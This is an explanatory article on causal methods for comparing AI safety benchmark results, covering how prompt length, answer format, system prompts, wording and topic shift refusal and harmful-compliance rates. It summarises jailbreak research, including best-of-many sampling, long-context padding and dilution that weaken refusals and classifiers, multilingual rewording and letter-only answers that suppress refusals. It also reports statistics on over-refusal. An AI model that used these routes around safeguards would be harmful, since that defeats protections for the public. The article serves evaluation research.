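# Adjusting AI safety benchmark comparisons for prompt length, format and topic

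## What safety benchmarks measure and what a causal comparison requires

An AI safety benchmark is a set of prompts and a rule for scoring a language model's replies. Some benchmarks contain requests that a model should refuse, such as help with a phishing website, and testers count how often the model helps anyway. Others contain harmless requests that sound alarming, and testers count how often the model refuses them. Developers and outside researchers run several models through a benchmark and rank them by the resulting percentages.

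Those percentages depend on the prompts as well as the model. A prompt's length, format and topic can all change the chance of a refusal. If model B received more prompts that tend to trigger refusals than model A did, part of the gap between their scores comes from the prompts. Statisticians face the same problem in medicine, where doctors give different treatments to patients who already differed. Their methods also apply to AI evaluation, which has an advantage over medicine because a tester can give both models the same prompt.

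### From prompt to percentage

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure in notation. A prompt P goes to a system L, which runs under a configuration φ and returns a response R = L(P; φ). The configuration includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places before the user's message), the temperature (how random the choice of each word is), the maximum reply length and similar settings. A judge J, which may be a person, a word-matching rule or another language model, reads the response alongside the prompt and returns 1 or 0. The score is the average of these values. The paper studies jailbreaking, meaning attempts to trick a model into complying with harmful requests, so a 1 means the attack succeeded. A refusal benchmark works the same way, but the judge answers a different question.

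*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 models with publicly downloadable weights on four benchmarks. OR-Bench contains harmless prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones, and XSTest pairs safe and unsafe prompts of matching structure. ToxiGen contains hate speech aimed at demographic groups, and BOLD contains mostly benign openings about such groups, taken from Wikipedia. The audit ran every model at temperature zero, so that it always produced its most probable next word, and put each prompt in the model's own chat template if it had one. Two judge models from different families then labelled more than 7.1 million prompt-response pairs, producing about 14.3 million labels.

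The judges labeled each response a *refusal*, *safe compliance* or *unsafe compliance*. One prompt asked for help creating a website of "debatable content" with a focus on free speech. Llama-3-8B answered that it could not create such a site, which is a refusal. If it had sketched a page layout and a comment policy, the label would have been safe compliance. In the audit's mildest example of unsafe compliance, a prompt asked for reasons why pregnant women should let their partners make decisions for them, and DeepSeek-R1-7B listed benefits.

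From these labels come the rates that matter for the rest of the subject. The refusal rate is the share of all prompts that a model declines to answer. The over-refusal rate restricts the count to harmless prompts, Pr(refusal | harmless prompt), and the harmful compliance rate is Pr(unsafe compliance | harmful prompt). When the prompts are attacks, the harmful compliance rate usually goes by the name attack success rate. On OR-Bench, with a Llama model as judge, Al Hasan and Biswas obtained the following figures, rounded to one decimal place and sorted by over-refusal:

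| Model | Over-refusal rate | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

All of these models are well behind today's best, but their results show that a tester has to report both how often a model refuses harmless prompts and how often it gives unsafe replies to harmful ones. Airavata refused far more harmless prompts than the others and still gave unsafe replies to nearly 12% of the harmful ones. Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.03, and the paper concludes that a model's refusal rate carries essentially no information about its vulnerability. That conclusion is a bit strong, because with 21 models the usual 95% interval around such a correlation runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate relationship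 in either direction remains possible.

### What the percentage estimates

A model that refuses 10% of harmless prompts and 90% of harmful ones has a refusal rate of 50% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each, but 18% on one where nine prompts in ten are harmless. A refusal rate therefore depends on the population of prompts as well as on the model. Statisticians call the exact quantity a study is meant to estimate its *estimand*, and defining it includes specifying the population.

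Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates are worth comparing only if their estimands, the quantities they are meant to estimate, are comparable and the scores measure those estimands validly. To define the estimand, they ask researchers to state a criterion for harmful output, a distribution of harmful requests, and the conditions under which the attacker works. The benchmark's prompts stand in for that distribution, and the judge stands in for the criterion. Similarly, they note, a clinical trial could not show that a new treatment is better by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate.

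Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine a published comparison of two jailbreak attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. A new attack called Generation Exploitation reached a success rate of 89%, against 31% for an established attack called GCG. But the new attack drew 392 responses to each prompt and picked the most promising, whereas GCG got only one. If a prompt has a 1% chance of drawing a harmful response on each try, the chance of at least one in 392 tries is about 98%. When Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models, the single-try success rate stayed near 20% under almost all of the sampling settings, while the best-of-many rate climbed as the settings became more random. Much of the new attack's apparent advantage could come just from scoring the best of many responses.

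Benchmark prompts can also misrepresent the harmful requests they are meant to stand for. Another study used 160 supposedly harmful requests, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed its ten prompts on political activities and judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would be plainly fine. A model that answers those two still gets a worse safety score, even though it has done nothing unsafe.

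### One prompt, two potential outcomes

Once the estimand is clear, whether model B refuses more than model A must be judged on the same prompts. The potential-outcomes framework formalises this comparison. Jerzy Neyman used the idea for randomised experiments in 1923, and Rubin (1974) extended it to nonrandomised studies in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*. Rubin advised researchers to randomise whenever possible but defended carefully controlled nonrandomised data as reasonable and often necessary.

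*Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) gives the definition of a causal effect that most people learn. It compares the outcomes a unit would have under different treatments. Here the unit is a prompt and the treatment is the model that answers it. Let Y(A) be 1 if model A would refuse the prompt and 0 if it would not, and define Y(B) likewise. The effect on that prompt of using B instead of A is Y(B) − Y(A). An effect is always relative to an alternative, so "the effect of model B" is meaningless without a comparison model. Holland also distinguishes causes from attributes. A tester can change the model and keep the prompt, but changing the topic produces a different prompt, so topic is an attribute of the unit in a comparison of models.

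Six invented prompts, all harmless, show the bookkeeping:

| Prompt | Y(A) | Y(B) | Y(B) − Y(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I kill a Python process? | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Suggest a name for a grey cat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Which household cleaners should I never mix? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Summarise this chapter on the history of poisons | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Convert three miles to kilometres | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Write a villain's speech for a school play | 0 | 1 | 1 |

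The average treatment effect, or ATE, is the mean of the last column:

ATE = E[Y(B) − Y(A)] = E[Y(B)] − E[Y(A)]

where E means the average over a stated population of prompts. Model A refuses three of the six and model B two, so the ATE is 2/6 − 3/6 = −1/6, or about 17 percentage points fewer refusals with B. The average conceals the school play, which B refuses and A does not.

In medicine, nobody can observe such a table, because each patient receives one treatment and the outcome under the other stays unknown. Holland named this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". In his example, a child spends a year on a new arithmetic programme, and no one can learn how the same child would have scored after a year on the old one. We can test a light switch in both positions, but Holland points out that comparing the results relies on two assumptions. Temporal stability means that the response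 does not depend on when the test happens, and causal transience means that the earlier test does not affect the later one.

A prompt's text does not change when a model answers it, and a tester can send copies to both models in the same minute. Imbens and Rubin (2015) still count the same object at two times as two units, and they regard treating those units as equivalent as an assumption. For prompts, this assumption is usually safe. It can fail if both tests share a conversation or a memory feature, because the earlier exchange then affects the later one, or if a provider updates a hosted model during the test. Random sampling also means that the same model may refuse a prompt on one try and answer it on the next. Y(A) is then best read as the outcome of a single draw, and the tester can repeat the prompt to estimate the model's refusal probability. The ATE is then the average difference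 between the two models' refusal probabilities across prompts.

The advantage disappears when the data come from ordinary use. A usage log records only one model's reply to each prompt, so every row of the table has an empty cell, and the comparison depends heavily on how each prompt came to reach its model. Imbens and Rubin use four imaginary patients to show that a raw comparison can favor the treatment that is worse on average. The patients would survive 1, 6, 1 and 8 years on a drug, and 7, 5, 5 and 7 years after surgery, so surgery adds two years on average. A doctor who knows these outcomes gives each patient the better option. The two surgery patients then live 7 and 5 years and the two drug patients 6 and 8, so the drug appears better by a year in the records.

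The same can happen with the six prompts. Suppose A receives the Python, cat and miles questions, and B receives the other three. In the log, A then refuses one of its three prompts and B refuses two of its three, so B looks 33 percentage points worse than A when it is actually 17 points better.

### When one reply per prompt is enough

An analyst can still recover the ATE from a log if three conditions hold. *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020) describes them as the conditions under which observational data can be analyzed as if they came from an experiment that assigned treatments at random, with probabilities that depend only on measured features. Let T be the model that answered, Y the recorded outcome and X the measured features of the prompt, such as its length, format and topic.

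*No unmeasured confounding* means that among prompts with the same X, the choice of model is unrelated to how either model would have responded. In symbols, Y(t) ⊥ T | X for t = A and t = B, where ⊥ reads "is independent of" and the bar reads "given". Hernán and Robins call this conditional exchangeability. In their example, it fails because surgeons prefer to give heart transplants to nonsmokers and nobody records who smokes. Similarly, some users in a log might try B only after A has refused them. Their prompts would be more sensitive than average and the log wouldn't record the earlier refusal, so B would look stricter than it is. No test on the data can rule this out, because it would require each prompt's response from the model that didn't receive it.

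*Overlap*, or positivity, means that every kind of prompt had some chance of reaching each model: 0 < Pr(T = B | X = x) < 1 for every value x that occurs in the population of interest. This probability is the propensity score, which several adjustment methods use. If a company routes every request containing code to B, its log contains no evidence of how A would have handled those requests. Analysts can often find such a gap by counting prompts by type and model, whereas they can't detect unmeasured confounding this way. Overlap is needed only for features that the analyst must adjust for. Hernán and Robins give the example of eye colour, which a heart-transplant study can ignore.

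*A well-defined treatment* means that the recorded outcome is the potential outcome under the model that answered: Y = Y(t) whenever T = t. This requires a clear definition of what "model B" refers to. Imbens and Rubin state the requirement in two parts. Treating one unit must not affect another, and a treatment must not come in hidden versions, as it would if some aspirin tablets in a trial had lost their strength. Prompts in a single long conversation can violate the first part. Hidden versions are probably a more common problem, because the same model name may cover several releases, with or without a system prompt, at various temperatures. How much detail suffices is a matter of judgement. Hernán and Robins remark that a study of running need not specify whether people circle the park clockwise. A server's location is presumably just as irrelevant to refusals, but a system prompt about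 safety is relevant.

In 1983, Rosenbaum and Rubin paired exchangeability with positivity and called the combination ignorability. Sending every prompt to both models meets both conditions because the choice of model then doesn't depend on the prompt, but the tester still needs to define the treatment.

### Which features to adjust for

Adjusting for every measurable variable can make a comparison worse, because whether to adjust for a variable depends on its causal relationship to the others. A small diagram can show these relationships, with an arrow from one variable to another meaning that the first affects the second. Hernán and Robins suggest picturing the paths in such a diagram as pipes through which association flows, whichever way the arrows point.

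A *confounder* is a common cause of treatment and outcome:

model ← topic → refusal

People who carry cigarette lighters get more lung cancer, although lighters don't cause it, because smoking leads to both. Similarly, if model B receives a larger share of medical questions than model A, and medical questions are refused more often, B will have a higher refusal rate even if the two models behave identically. Comparing the models within each topic removes this source of bias.

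A *mediator* lies on the route from treatment to outcome:

model → response length → harmful label

Aspirin lowers the risk of heart disease by reducing the clumping of blood platelets. If that were its only route, then among people with equally low clumping those who took aspirin would fare no better than the rest, and a researcher who compared only such people would conclude that aspirin does nothing. By the same logic, an analyst who compares two models only on responses of equal length throws away whatever part of their difference runs through length. Prompt length and response length can therefore call for opposite treatment, though both are counts of words. (Length may also sway the judge, which is a separate complication.)

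A *collider* is a common effect:

model → complaint ← refusal

A collider blocks the path it sits on unless the analyst selects on it. Selecting on it opens the path and creates an association between otherwise unrelated variables. Suppose models A and B refuse equally often, and users complain about refusals from both but also complain that A is slow. Slowness then accounts for many of the complaints about A, so refusals make up a larger share of the complaints about B. An analyst who saw only the complaints would wrongly conclude that B refuses more.

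An *effect modifier* is a feature across whose values the size of the effect differs. It needs no arrow into the treatment:

model → refusal ← prompt length

The diagram shows only that both variables affect refusals, so researchers have to estimate the effect modification from the data. The modification can be drastic. In an invented example from Hernán and Robins, a transplant raises the risk of death in women and lowers it by the same amount in men, so the average effect is zero even though the transplant affects both groups. A feature such as topic may also influence both which model people use and how much the models differ.

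The computer scientist Judea Pearl turned these pictures into rules in the 1990s. A path is blocked if the analyst has adjusted for a non-collider on it, or if it contains a collider and the analyst has adjusted for neither the collider nor anything it affects. A backdoor path is a non-causal path from treatment to outcome that begins with an arrow *into* the treatment. Under Pearl's backdoor criterion, a set of variables Z is sufficient for adjustment if it contains nothing that the treatment affects and blocks every backdoor path. The causal effect is then the average of the comparisons within each level of Z, weighted by how common that level is. In the examples above, Z should include topic but not response length or complaints. It should include prompt length if prompt length also influences which model people choose.

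Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, made an early application of the criterion to language models, with the model as treatment and its score on factual questions as outcome. They tested four models, now outdated, including BERT and GPT-2. On questions about which languages a person speaks, rewording the prompt raised BERT-large's accuracy from 3.90% to 65.44%. The ranking of the four models changed with the wording on nearly 97% of the types of fact they tested. They attribute this to a backdoor path: linguistic habits shape both the text a model learns from and the way testers phrase questions, so the phrasing favors some models.

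This seems to contradict the claim that identical prompts rule out confounding by format, but the disagreement is mostly about the estimand. Under Pearl's rules, holding the wording fixed blocks the path that Cao and colleagues drew, so the measured gap is the true effect of swapping models on that wording. It does not show the gap on other wordings, which makes wording an effect modifier. Their remedy, averaging over a stated distribution of phrasings, fits this reading.

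## How much length, format and topic change measured safety

A prompt feature can distort a comparison only if it changes the score. Researchers have tested length, answer format, system prompts and wording by changing one feature in a fixed set of requests and running the same model again. The effects are often large, and the same change often raises one model's score and lowers another's, which makes the effects hard to correct for by subtraction.

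### Length

The largest shifts come from agents, meaning models that call tools and work through a task in steps. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, used AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives an agent harmful tasks and simulated tools, such as an imitation web search, and measures how much of each task it completes. They picked the easiest version of its 44 tasks, with step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to call first, so that length would be the main obstacle. Then they padded the prompts with up to 200,000 tokens of extra text. (A token is a word or part of one, and 200,000 of them would fill a long novel.)

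The padding came in four types: random tokens, passages of fiction, articles related to the task's category, and descriptions of other tasks with an instruction to ignore them. It came either before the task, which imitates a long history of earlier work, or after it, which imitates a user who keeps adding material.

With random tokens after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on the harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%, but the paper gives two figures for the fall and doesn't reconcile them. The abstract reports a drop to about 10%, while the results section describes refusals as "half as high", which would be about 40%. It is therefore safe to conclude only that Grok's refusals at least halved. With 44 tasks, a rate near 40% has a 95% margin of error of roughly 14 points either way, and both models' rates changed by much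 more than that.

Of the other two models, GPT-5 refused at a very high rate regardless of length, while DeepSeek-V3.1's refusals dipped slightly and then jumped near its limit of 128,000 tokens. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose at first but was lower at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000. A straight line would therefore misrepresent the relationship between length and refusal rate for that model, let alone for all four.

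It's debatable how much of this reflects safety. On harmless tasks, GPT-4.1-nano's score fell from 80% to 40% at 200,000 tokens, and Grok's fell to zero. Grok also completed far less of the harmful tasks, so it had stopped refusing without becoming more useful to a criminal. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggers some of the extra refusals. That seems likely, since "I can't help with that" is a reasonable reply to a long stretch of random tokens.

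For the other padding types and positions, the paper compares how much of the harmful tasks the agents completed. GPT-4.1-nano completed the most with fiction as padding, followed by related articles, random tokens and other tasks. Padding before the task did less damage than padding after it for both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok. GPT-4.1-nano's refusals also varied by topic, starting to rise sharply at around 50,000 tokens for tasks involving financial fraud and illegal activities, earlier than in other categories.

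Later models also differ in how much long contexts reduce their safety. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested plainly stated harmful requests placed in 64,000 tokens of context. GPT-5.2 stayed at 100% safe responses, while Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 55%. The average over 15 models was still 95%.

Longer prompts may lower measured safety mainly by diluting the harmful content. *LongGuard* (2026) tested safety classifiers, separate models that screen text for harmful content. As harmless filler stretched the input from 250 to 32,000 tokens, the share of unsafe texts they caught fell from 76% to 25%. When the added text repeated the unsafe passage instead, they still caught about two thirds at 32,000 tokens, so most of the loss came from dilution. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content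 in Harmless Tasks* (2026) lengthened harmful text while keeping its meaning nearly constant. This made little difference for most of the models it tested, all now old, but Llama 2 and Llama 3 gave considerably more harmful responses as the text approached their maximum input length.

Comparisons among short prompts may need little correction for length. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) studied requests to rewrite hateful sentences in clean language, and the sentences that models wrongly refused were about as long as the rest. Length probably matters less when comparing 20-word prompts with 60-word prompts than when comparing short chats with agent logs.

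### Answer format

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested five models on 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended formats. The open-ended format raised scores by 4.8 points on BBQ, a test of social bias, by 5.7 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and by 19.6 points on sycophancy questions, which test whether a model resists simply agreeing with the user's stated opinion. It lowered scores by 9.2 points on MMLU, a general knowledge test included for comparison.

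These gaps don't show that the models became safer or less safe. A program read off the chosen letter in the multiple-choice format, whereas a language model judged the written replies, so each gap mixes a change in behaviour with a change in scoring. The sycophancy results are still awkward for anyone who wants to rank the models. The table shows the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion:

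| Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% | +2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% | +32.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% | +16.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% | +31.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% | +14.3 |

GPT-5.2 beats Opus by 15 points in one format and loses to it by 15 points in the other. These figures come from only 70 sycophancy questions, so the exact size of each gap is uncertain, but a 30-point swing is unlikely to be due to chance.

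Gringras ran the format test to explain a puzzling result from a larger experiment on scaffolds, the software that developers wrap around a model to make it work in steps. The experiment compared six models across 60,112 scored responses. Two scaffolds lowered the pooled safety score by 0.8 points each, but a third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3 points. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, sends each part to a separate call of the model and then combines the answers. It usually dropped the multiple-choice options, so the separate calls answered an open-ended question. Putting the options back recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss in four models, and none of it in Llama 4.

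On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, although the pooled score changed by only 0.4 points.

The rule for counting refusals can matter as much as the format. Gringras found that replacing the judge model with a search for refusal keywords would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that keyword matching can miscount in both directions. GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers anyway, so keyword matching put its refusal rate at 32.8%, while judges put it at 20.9%. Claude Opus 5 refuses in a conversational tone that keywords miss, so its rate came out at 7.0% instead of the judges' 11.5%. Keyword matching therefore widened the gap between the two models from 9 points to 26. *Safety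 Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) likewise found that changing the scorer affected unsafe rates more than changing the set of prompts.

Scoring can't fully explain format effects, though. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, as they answered WMDP. This benchmark has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. With the options removed, Llama refused in about 10% of runs and Qwen in about 1%. With the options and an instruction to output only a letter, both almost never refused. They were also about as accurate on the questions they tended to refuse as on the others. A WMDP score therefore measures what a model knows and provides very little evidence about whether the model would refuse to share it.

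To see when a refusal forms, Epifantsev and colleagues estimated at each layer of the model which word it was about to produce. For Llama, they used the probability of starting with "I" as the refusal signal, because 99.5% of its refusals but only 1.7% of its other replies began that way. On open-ended questions, the signal built up gradually from about layer 11. On multiple-choice questions, Llama's prediction settled on a letter between layers 15 and 18, and the refusal signal stayed near zero throughout.

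They then varied the instructions on 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form but answered correctly in multiple choice. The refusal signal was about 0.5 when the prompt showed the options without requiring a bare letter as the answer, and about 0.05 when it added that requirement. The options alone left much of the refusal behaviour intact, so the instruction to output a letter caused most of the drop in refusal.

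The last experiment is less convincing. If choosing a letter competes with refusing, disabling the parts of the network that choose the letter should bring refusals back. Switching off the ten components most responsible for that choice in Llama raised the refusal signal from under 0.01 to about 0.05, and switching off random components did not. This supports the idea, but the recovery was small, and the same intervention failed to bring refusals back in Qwen.

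### System prompts and wording

An operator's system prompt also changes refusals, even when the user's request stays the same. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models with eight families of system prompt, including one that told the model to answer directly and one that told it to refuse unsafe requests. They wanted to know whether a prompt makes a model better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, or just quicker to refuse everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates the two:

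d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, F is the share of safe requests that it refuses, and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means that the model's refusals better separate unsafe requests from safe ones. A lower c means that the model is more likely to refuse any request.

System prompts mostly changed c, which averaged 0.553 under the "answer" prompts and 0.302 under the "refuse" prompts. For a model with a near-average d′ of 2.4, going from the first value to the second would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82% and refusals of safe requests from about 4% to 7%. A tester who used only unsafe requests would miss the increase in refusals of safe ones.

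All 13 models moved in the same direction between these two kinds of prompt. The evidence is weaker for the strongest models, since GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered only 28 to 30 of the requests. The labels are also uncertain, because a human rater agreed with them on 69% of 105 sampled responses from those three models.

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that much of the change in refusals between ordinary chat and tool use appears once the prompt mentions an available tool, before any instruction to use it.

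Researchers first documented models' sensitivity to wording in ordinary accuracy tests. FormatSpread, a 2023 method, varies trivial choices such as separators, spacing and capital letters. These changes shifted accuracy by up to 76 points, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026). SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, applied a similar idea to safety by rewriting unsafe requests in slang, other languages and ciphers, and with misspellings.

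Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, ran a cleaner version of this experiment. They wrote each of 370 harmful requests in five ways and sent identical text to five models. Machine translation and a rule-based program produced three of the four rewrites, since a safety-trained model might refuse to rephrase a harmful request. These are the harmful compliance rates:

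| Model | Original English | Paraphrase | Chinese | Mixed English and Chinese | Indirect question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 7.3% | 13.5% | 7.3% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 6.2% | 4.3% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.2% | 15.1% | 15.1% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.3% | 7.8% | 6.5% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 13.8% | 20.0% | 19.2% | 6.8% |

GPT-4o-mini complied with half as many harmful requests as Gemini 2.5 Pro in the original English, but Gemini was safer in Chinese. Only six of the table's 20 comparisons with the original wording were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and five of those were decreases in compliance. The one significant increase was for GPT-4o-mini in Chinese, where 24 responses changed from safe to unsafe and two changed from unsafe to safe.

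Gemini 2.5 Pro's results also show why a refusal rate can mislead. Its refusals fell from 71% in English to 59% in Chinese, which looks like a loss of safety, yet its harmful compliance rate halved. Many more of its Chinese replies were neither refusals nor useful to a criminal. (Replies stopped at 256 tokens, which may have cut some off before they reached anything harmful.)

Results for individual requests changed more than the averages show. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of requests were safe in the original wording but unsafe in at least one other. To check whether this was noise, Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording to two of the models five times at temperature zero, and no request that had been safe became unsafe. Rewording also caused 6% to 18% of harmless prompts to go from answered to refused.

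### Topic

Topic appears to have a large effect. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the same 200 harmful prompts to 16 models. The models failed to comply with 95% of the prompts about violent crimes but only 47% of those seeking specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice. The prompts are split across 14 categories, so each category has few prompts, and those prompts differ in severity and phrasing as well as topic. Because changing the topic means changing the prompt, such figures show how refusals vary across topics but do not isolate the effect of topic.

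In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tried to compare how much several features matter. They asked 16 open models to do three harmless tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating politeness and rating offensiveness. They also varied the phrasing in nine ways and asked the models to answer as one of 15 personas, such as "a Black person" or "an able-bodied person". There were too many combinations to run them all, so they drew ten random combinations of persona and phrasing for each text, which came to about 127,000 prompts per model.

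On average, the models refused 1.4% of the logic prompts, 5.6% of the politeness prompts and 14.7% of the offensiveness prompts. The study ranked the features using a logistic regression, which treats the log-odds of a refusal as a sum of contributions from the model, task, persona and phrasing. The coefficient for offensiveness was 4.16, so switching from the logic task to the offensiveness task multiplied the odds of a refusal by about 64, with the other features held fixed.

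The study also calculated a sensitivity index for each feature. For a yes-or-no outcome such as refusal, the index takes the distance between the refusal rate at each value of a feature and the overall rate, averages those distances, and rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1. Model had the highest index, followed by task, persona and phrasing. With the three tasks weighted equally, the published refusal rates give an average distance, before rescaling, of about 9 percentage points for model and 5 for task.

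This ranking depends heavily on which models were tested. Two Llama 2 models refused 77% and 87% of the offensiveness prompts, far more than any other model. Without them, the average distances shrink to 2.6 points for model and 1.9 for task. A study with only current models, or with a more alarming set of tasks, could easily rank task first.

Phrasing came last, perhaps because its effects partly cancel across models. Some phrasings let the model explain its answer, while others required only a label. Qwen1.5-32B refused 52% of the offensiveness prompts when it could answer freely and 17% overall. Since free answers made up a third of the prompts, they accounted for nearly all of its refusals. Llama-2-13B refused 74% when it could answer freely and 87% overall, so it must have refused more often when the prompt required a label. The paper lists both among the models that refuse more when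 free to explain, which seems inconsistent with its averages for Llama. The regression can't show that a phrasing has opposite effects on different models, because it gives each phrasing a single coefficient for all 16 models.

The refusal counts also call for some caution, because Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues identified refusals by their opening words, including "no,". An ordinary answer that began that way would have counted as a refusal.

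### Why one correction cannot fit every model

Suppose an analyst has Grok's refusal rate at 200,000 tokens and GPT-4.1-nano's rate without padding, and wants to correct for length. Length raised GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate by 35 points and lowered Grok's by 40 (the smaller of the two published falls for Grok), an average change of −2.5 points. Removing that average from Grok's padded rate of 40% gives an estimate of 42.5% without padding, but the actual rate was 80%.

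Any single correction value will be wrong by at least 37.5 points for one of the two models, because that is half the distance between +35 and −40.

The gap between the models changes with prompt length, which makes length an effect modifier. Without padding, Grok refuses 75 percentage points more often than GPT-4.1-nano. At 200,000 tokens, the two refuse equally often if Grok's refusal rate is 40%, and Grok refuses 30 points less often if its rate is 10%. The analyst therefore has to state the length, or mix of lengths, the comparison applies to and estimate the effect of length separately for each model.

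Applying the same correction to every model is more likely to work when all the models move in the same direction, as all 13 did between the "answer" and "refuse" system prompts. But models can still move by different amounts. All five models in the format experiment resisted the user's opinion more often in open-ended questions, but the increase was 3 points for GPT-5.2 and 33 for Opus.

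## When these features confound a comparison and when they do not

Suppose two models each receive 1,000 harmful prompts and give the following numbers of harmful answers. The data are invented, and later sections reuse them.

| Prompt length | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 40 of 800 (5%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| Long | 60 of 200 (30%) | 192 of 800 (24%) |
| All | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |

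B's overall harmful compliance rate is twice A's, yet B complies less often with short prompts and less often with long ones. Each overall rate is an average of the short and long rates, weighted by the share of prompts of each length:

A: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%

B: 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 24% = 20%

Both models comply far more often with long prompts, and B received four times as many of them as A. B therefore has a higher average compliance rate, even though it complies less often than A at each prompt length.

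Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025), which tests language models on statistical pitfalls, defines it as an association that reverses or disappears within subgroups defined by a confounder. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) illustrates it with university admissions. Department A admits a smaller share of its applicants than Department B overall, but a larger share of both science applicants and humanities applicants. This can happen if a larger share of Department A's applicants come from the group that both departments mostly reject.

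The table alone can't tell an analyst whether to trust the overall rates or the rates by length. If people bring long prompts to B for reasons of their own, length is a confounder and the rates by length give the fairer comparison. But suppose B tends to ask users for more detail, and they respond with longer requests. Length is then a mediator:

model → prompt length → harmful answer

In that case, using B really does cause the higher overall rate, so the same numbers are evidence against B. The analyst therefore has to know how each model came to receive its prompts.

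### All models answer the same prompts

Most benchmarks send every prompt to every model, so nothing connects a prompt's length to the model that answers it:

model → harmful answer ← prompt length

Both models then face the same share of long prompts. If that share is w, the difference between their overall rates is

overall gap = (1 − w) × gap on short prompts + w × gap on long prompts

In the invented data, B's rate is 1 point lower than A's on short prompts and 6 points lower on long ones. If A and B were tested on the same prompts, B's overall rate would be between 1 and 6 points lower, so the reversal could not occur. The size of the gap would still depend on w, which makes length an effect modifier.

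The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often Beam and two other models with downloadable weights refused the same 100,000 prompts. The prompts were drawn at random from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Beam refused 2.3% of them, Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7% and GPT-OSS-120B 4.3%. Each rate has a margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points, and differences in prompt length can't explain the gaps because all three models received the same prompts. However, the sample included only English prompts of up to 5,000 words from single-turn conversations. The order could easily change for agents working with very long inputs, since Hadeliya and colleagues found that padding raised one model's refusals and lowered another's.

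Rankings also vary by topic when all models get the same prompts. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) ranked models separately on each subject and found that a typical model's best and worst ranks were five places apart. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) ranked ten models using human preference data. Qwen-Max came fourth overall but last in one prompt category. The 95% intervals for its rank overlap (1 to 8 overall and 6 to 10 in that category), so some of the drop may be noise.

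An overall average can also hide harm. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a model to be fairer about one attribute makes it less fair about others. The pooled results showed no such spillover, but splitting them by context revealed significant declines in fairness in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability status. The paper calls this Simpson's paradox, but if the model faced the same questions before and after training, confounding does not explain the difference. The effect varied between contexts, and averaging diluted the declines. In that case the pooled average is correct but leaves out what most readers would want to know.

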